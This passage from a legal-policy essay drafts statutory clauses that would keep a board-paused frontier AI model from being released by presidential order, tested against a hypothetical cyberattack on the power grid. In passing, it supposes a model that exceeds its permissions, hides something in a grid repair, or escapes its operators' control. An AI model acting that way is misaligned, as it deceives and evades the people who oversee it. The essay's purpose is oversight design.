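Export law belongs on the list although it mostly restricts things. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identifies the Defense Production Act, the export rules and IEEPA as among the most promising laws the government could already use to oversee AI. A president who wanted to release a paused model might look for authority in the same laws. For example, he could license the company to run the model from a foreign data center and argue that the statute did not apply there.

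The definitions therefore have to cover use abroad, as well as copies:

> "Paused system" means a system that the Board has paused, any copy or modified version of it, and any later model that the same developer trains mainly on its outputs. "Put into use" means to run a paused system anywhere in the world, except in a test that the Board has approved.

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a broader version of the first definition. An emergency order under that bill would also cover versions a developer made by fine-tuning the model, pruning it or merging it with another, as well as later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, whoever built them. The draft above covers only models from the same developer, because another company might not know that its training data came from a paused model.

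The FRONTIER Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" would be dangerous to copy because it excludes "lawful federal activity," according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If the board could pause a model only for a catastrophic risk in that sense, government lawyers would argue that the government's own use of the model on the grid did not count.

The next clause deals with conflicting laws:

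> (b) This section applies notwithstanding any other law, whenever enacted. A later law limits this section, including the right to sue in subsection (g), only if it cites this section by number and states that it permits the use of a paused system.

After *Dorsey*, the crack-sentencing case, the second sentence can defeat only a vague claim of permission. The wording requires both a citation and a statement about paused systems because a citation alone might appear in a list of laws that few members read, while the statement would be harder to miss.

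A pending U.S. House reform bill uses "notwithstanding" more precisely. Its clause suspends one named procedure for cutting off appropriated money, and only until January 20, 2029, so a judge can see exactly which law loses force and for how long. Subsection (b) cannot be as precise because it has to cover laws that do not exist yet, but subsection (a) can name the laws already in force.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, the AGI statute would also have to satisfy that bill's express-reference clause. Otherwise a developer could argue that section 8(l) made the board's pause unenforceable, and the bill would give the developer a right to sue. The AGI statute should refer expressly to section 8 and state that the board may pause a system despite that section.

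### Two models for an emergency procedure

An exclusivity clause is easier to defend when the statute has its own fast procedure, as FISA did. Two existing texts show different ways to write such a clause.

The first is section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* lets the Commission suspend any license it has granted under the Act if it judges this necessary to "the common defense and security." It can do so only when Congress declares war or a national emergency, so a president's declaration would not be enough.

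This trigger would suit a release of a paused model, because Congress would have to vote on the emergency first. But besides suspending licenses during the emergency, the Commission may use section 108 to order a licensed facility to operate and to order entry into the plant to run it. For an AI model, an order to operate would be the override itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now holds the licensing power, and since *Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss its members. If a drafter copied the whole section, the president could obtain a release through a compliant board as soon as Congress declared war.

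The section's last sentence requires the government to pay just compensation for damage caused by operating a facility. An AGI statute could similarly require the government to compensate people harmed by a model it had released.

The second text is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in April 2024. It would create a new agency to license advanced AI, with an administrator whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Accounts of its emergency powers differ. The blogger thezvi writes in *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading, that the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year and would need Congress to go further. A critic put the duration at six months, and the Center's director, Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two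 months without presidential approval. Together, the accounts suggest that the agency could act first, the president would have to agree within two months, and Congress would decide after a year. The Center's later version, *Model Legislation* (2025), also includes emergency powers.

The model bill's order of approvals is sensible for stopping a model, since the regulator can act quickly and elected officials review the decision later. It would be risky as the basis for the board's ordinary pauses, because a president who wanted the model running would only have to withhold approval for two months.

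The powers in the model bill include suspending permits, limiting access to hardware, imposing a general moratorium and seizing model weights. Nearly all of these would restrict AI, but a government that had seized the weights could also run the model. If an AGI statute includes a power to seize weights, it should allow officials to store the weights but forbid using them.

The draft uses the model bill's speed for stopping a system, in subsection (h) below, and requires a vote for releasing one:

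> (c)(1) No person may put a paused system into use unless four members of the Board vote to release it.
> (2) The President may request an emergency release at any hour. The Board shall decide within six hours. A refusal is a decision.
> (3) If the Board does not decide in time, the President may order the system to run for up to 72 hours on computers with no connection to a network in public use. This paragraph does not apply if a dismissal left the Board with fewer than four members.
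> (4) This subsection is the only means of putting a paused system into use.

Congress could still permit a release by passing a law that satisfies subsection (b). Paragraph (3) covers the case where the blackout has cut off the board. Its members might be unreachable for reasons unrelated to the president, and an absolute ban would then give him his best argument for ignoring the statute. The isolated computers keep the model away from the real grid, but if an attack had already damaged the operators' test systems, engineers could have nowhere to run it.

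The military exemption drafted for the labor-law case should go in a separate section, so that a ruling on one section does not decide the other.

### Notice, expiry and money

> (d) An order under subsection (c)(3) has no effect until the Board receives a copy. It becomes void after 48 hours unless the President has sent both houses of Congress the order, the facts behind it and the location of every copy of the system in use.

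The FRONTIER Act requires its notices to Congress to be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary, a rule worth copying. But its section on emergency orders sets no consequence for sending the notice late. Under subsection (d) of the draft, a missing notice would itself end the order, so a judge could rule against the order without weighing the harm.

The three-item requirement matters because presidents have met notice duties with a sentence or two. A judge can check whether a letter gives a location. Whether the stated facts are adequate is more arguable, and the government would ask the judge to defer on that question.

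> (e) An order under subsection (c)(3) expires after 72 hours, and no official may renew it. The President may not make a second emergency request on the same facts. A continuing attack, outage or threat counts as the same facts. If the facts are new, only a vote of the Board may release the system.

The FRONTIER Act would similarly bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same or similar use of a model unless the facts were "materially different." That protects a developer fairly well, but the Campbell orders showed how easily an official can find a new fact. The last sentence of subsection (e) therefore sends every new set of facts to the board, with no second use of the 72-hour exception. The draft's bar applies only to presidential requests, so the company could still ask the board to lift the pause whenever it had better evidence about the model.

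> (f) No officer may use federal money, staff, equipment or electricity to run a paused system. No officer may accept its use free of charge, or promise to cover a developer's losses or penalties for running it.

Subsection (f) covers staff and equipment as well as money because running a finished model costs so little. It also covers free help, because the law against accepting voluntary services (31 U.S.C. 1342) makes an exception for emergencies that threaten human life or property. A blackout would qualify, and a developer eager to have its model back in service might well offer that help.

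The most useful part of the ban may be that it stops officials from promising to cover a company's losses. The company's lawyers would worry about lawsuits if the model damaged the grid, and they would ask the government to accept that risk before the company agreed to anything. Officials who made such a promise would be committing federal money, which Congress controls more firmly than almost anything else.

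### Lawsuits, penalties and empty seats

> (g)(1) The following may sue the United States, any officer or the developer to enforce this section: the Board; a current or dismissed member of the Board; a State; and an operator or customer of a network on which a paused system is running or about to run. The United States waives its immunity.
> (2) The United States District Court for the District of Columbia shall hear the case within 24 hours and decide the facts afresh. A plaintiff need not show irreparable harm. The suit covers every later order releasing the same system.
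> (3) A developer that runs a paused system owes the plaintiffs $10 million for each day it does so. The only defense is a release under subsection (c).

Several of these terms are adapted from the FRONTIER Act, which uses them to enforce orders against developers. Its penalty is also up to $10 million a day, and a court must issue an injunction against a violator without the usual showing of irreparable harm. State attorneys general could enforce the bill's reporting and auditing rules, but only the U.S. Attorney General could sue to enforce an emergency order. A letter like the ones Pam Bondi sent to Apple and Google over TikTok would leave nobody to enforce the emergency orders.

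The FRONTIER Act also has criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison. These would deter a company in most situations, but a president who had asked it to break the law could pardon its executives and forgive fines owed to the United States. He could not so easily forgive money owed to a state or a utility, so subsection (g) makes the penalty payable to the plaintiffs.

Naming plaintiffs does not guarantee that a court will hear them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people need a concrete injury even when Congress has given them a right to sue. A hospital on the affected network could show that the model was about to control its power supply. The board's position is weaker. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its members or order them to drop the case, and judges may see the suit as a dispute inside the executive branch.

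The 2024 model bill tried to provide a check inside the agency. A reader whom thezvi quotes praised it for giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough. The president could now dismiss that official too, so subsection (g) lets dismissed members keep the right to sue. A court might still decide that their injury ended with their salary. The utilities, their customers and the states are more dependable plaintiffs.

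> (h) Vacancies do not change the number of votes that subsection (c) requires. A paused system stays paused while the Board has fewer than four members. The President, or any one member of the Board, may stop a system for up to 30 days.

This draft keeps the four-vote rule and default from the discussion of *Slaughter*, but adds a way to stop a dangerous model that nobody has paused yet. Without its last sentence, a president could prevent the board from pausing anything by leaving the seats empty. A president could still do so by dismissing all five members, unless Congress also let a state ask a judge for a temporary stop.

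### From the first night to day 40

Suppose these clauses are in force when the foreign government blacks out several states, two months into the board's pause on the model.

**Day 0.** The president uses the existing 2015 cyber emergency to order the company to deploy the model. *House Document 118-75*, a message from President Biden to Congress, had already extended that emergency to AI. It dealt with records on foreign customers training large models. The Energy Secretary also sends the company a priority contract and orders the utilities to connect to its servers. Subsection (a) covers all three orders, and the company has no legal duty to obey any of them.

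The company might obey anyway. If it wants its model back, it could have the software running on the grid before a judge has read the complaint, and no clause in the draft would physically prevent that. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring developers to encrypt the weights of a paused model and give the board part of the key. The company then could not start the model alone, although the government would have to protect the board's part from theft.

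At hour 6, the president also uses the lawful procedure and asks the board for a release. Two of the five members live in the blacked-out region and nobody can reach them, so the board cannot produce four votes. Once the deadline passes, subsection (c)(3) lets the president run the model for 72 hours on an isolated copy of the grid's software. He sends the board a copy of the order.

The model could still help by finding the intruders' software on the copy, so that human teams could remove the same files from the real grid. The teams would have to check its findings, because a model that might exceed its permissions could also hide something in a repair. The statute should also explicitly allow passing on a list of files but prohibit running the model's code on the live network.

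**Day 1.** One of the missing members returns, and the board votes on live deployment. Two members refuse. Subsection (c)(2) counts their refusal as a decision, so a new request can no longer use the missed-deadline exception. The isolated run may continue until its 72 hours end.

**Day 2.** The 48-hour notice deadline arrives. The White House has briefed eight congressional leaders in secret but has not told the two houses where the copies are running. Under subsection (d), the order is void and the company must shut the model down. The weak point is proving the violation, because if the White House and the company both claim that they sent the full notice, the board would need access to the classified version to show that they had not.

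**Day 3.** Assume instead that the notice was complete. The order expires, and the president asks for another 72 hours because the attackers have reached a new utility. Subsection (e) treats a continuing attack as the same facts. Government lawyers would argue that a second intrusion is a separate attack, perhaps by a different group, and a judge might agree. The request would then go to the board, which the president still could not bypass.

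On day 4, the president dismisses the two members who refused and publishes the dismissals. The remaining three vote for release, but subsection (c) requires four votes. If Congress has enacted the separate clause on dismissals, nobody may release the model until day 34.

The president could respond by signing the release himself, but subsection (c) requires votes by members, so he would have to persuade a court that Congress cannot require votes at all.

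**Days 5 to 9.** The company connects the model to one utility under the priority contract, and the Attorney General promises not to prosecute. A state whose hospitals use that network sues under subsection (g). The judge holds a hearing within a day, finds that the contract gives no authority to run a paused system, and orders the company to disconnect it.

The state would have a strong case, but many customers would support the company because they want their power back, and the judge would hear from them too. Subsection (g) removes the need to prove irreparable harm, so the judge would not have to weigh a long blackout against the danger of a model escaping its operators' control.

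The government appeals and asks the Supreme Court to suspend the order. The draft is most likely to fail here, because a suspension like the one in the 2019 border wall case would let the model run on the grid while the appeal continued. Congress can declare in the statute that the injury is irreparable, but the justices would still decide how much weight to give that declaration against an ongoing attack.

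On day 30, the ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit would do little here even if it had become law, because the president relied on an older emergency and a priority contract. Where the limit did end an emergency, the U.S. House version would return transferred money that the government had not yet committed. It would also preserve pending lawsuits, so the state's case would continue.

**On day 34**, the hold after the dismissals ends. If the Senate has confirmed a new member, the board has four votes and can release the model lawfully. The draft does not prevent this, and after *Slaughter* it probably could not. By then, though, the Senate will have voted in public on the nominee, knowing that the nominee's first task would be to vote on the release.

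On day 40, with the power restored, the company asks to keep the model connected in case the attackers return. If the board has not released the model, subsection (c) still requires four votes, and the company still lacks the necessary evidence.

If a drafter borrowed the FRONTIER Act's timetable for overrides, the first decision on the government's order might not come until day 40. The bill gives a developer ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order and gives the Secretary another 30 to decide. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer can survive a wrongful stop for that long, but a grid operator might not survive if a system is wrongly released.

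### The Article II objection

The president's lawyers would argue that no statute can stop the commander in chief from using a tool he needs against an enemy attack. The draft does restrict him, and the argument might succeed in the military case. The argument is weaker for the utilities' networks after *Youngstown*, and Congress can regulate a dangerous product that companies sell across state lines.

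Section 108 adds some historical support. In 1954, during the Cold War, Congress let a commission decide whether to operate a private reactor in an emergency, but only if Congress had made a declaration. President Eisenhower signed the law. Nobody appears to have tested the section in court, so it is better evidence of what Congress and the president once accepted than of what the Constitution requires.

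The draft also leaves the president free to command troops, use any AI system that the board has not paused, and stop any system immediately. A judge would therefore be ruling on the use of one tool, not on the president's power to respond to an attack.

If a court does find that the draft goes too far, the statute should specify what remains. The 2024 model bill approached this by telling courts to amend an unconstitutional provision instead of striking it down. thezvi thought that all laws should do the same, but judges are reluctant to rewrite statutes. A clause with a ready-made fallback is safer:

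> If a court holds that subsection (c) cannot limit the President's command of the armed forces, subsection (c) continues to apply to every other person and to every system on a civilian network.

### The objection from speed

A cyberattack can do a lot of damage in six hours, and someone on a ventilator could die while the board deliberates. The draft accepts that risk because a release could do more harm than the delay.

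Part of the delay is avoidable. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a messaging system the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She recommends a similar channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. That channel could also carry a president's request to the board and bring back the company's latest test results.

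If an attack is over in three minutes, a faster channel would not help, and the president would not have time to read a briefing and sign an order. Only a system already in place could respond, so the statute should tell the board to approve defensive models in advance, with conditions, and to rehearse emergency requests every year. The president would then have less reason to demand a paused model, because an approved one would be available on the first night.

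The strongest argument for speed is about stopping a model. thezvi dislikes emergency powers, but argues that a president must be able to order a project to shut down in a real emergency, and that waiting for Congress to pass a law is not a workable alternative. Subsection (h) gives the president that power without a vote, for 30 days at a time. A president could use it against a company he disliked, so the developer should have a right to a prompt hearing, which the FRONTIER Act already provides.

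### The difficulty of passing it

An AGI statute would face the same obstacles as the ARTICLE ONE Act, including a president reluctant to sign a bill limiting presidential power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, with "limited movement toward enacted legislation."

The FRONTIER Act makes the prospect somewhat better than it looks. Members who support its exclusivity clause have accepted that Congress can bind the president by name in an AI emergency. They would only have to accept the same rule for a release that they accept for a stop. Developers would be harder to persuade, since this clause, unlike that bill's, would not protect them.

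Congress could also add the clauses to a larger bill. One candidate is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A board could rely on that office for technical staff. Another candidate is the Defense Production Act's regular renewal bill, which a president who depends on the act's powers is less likely to veto.

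A president may also want something in return for accepting limits on releasing a paused model. Subsection (h) would give him a clear, quick power to stop a private company's model, which no federal statute now provides. The trade is reasonable for both sides.

If negotiators had to give something up, losing the reporting and spending clauses would weaken the statute least. The ban in subsection (a), the four-vote rule and the right to sue depend on one another. Without the ban, the government could rely on another statute. Without the four-vote rule, the president could replace the dissenting members overnight, and without the right to sue, the Attorney General could decline to enforce the rest.
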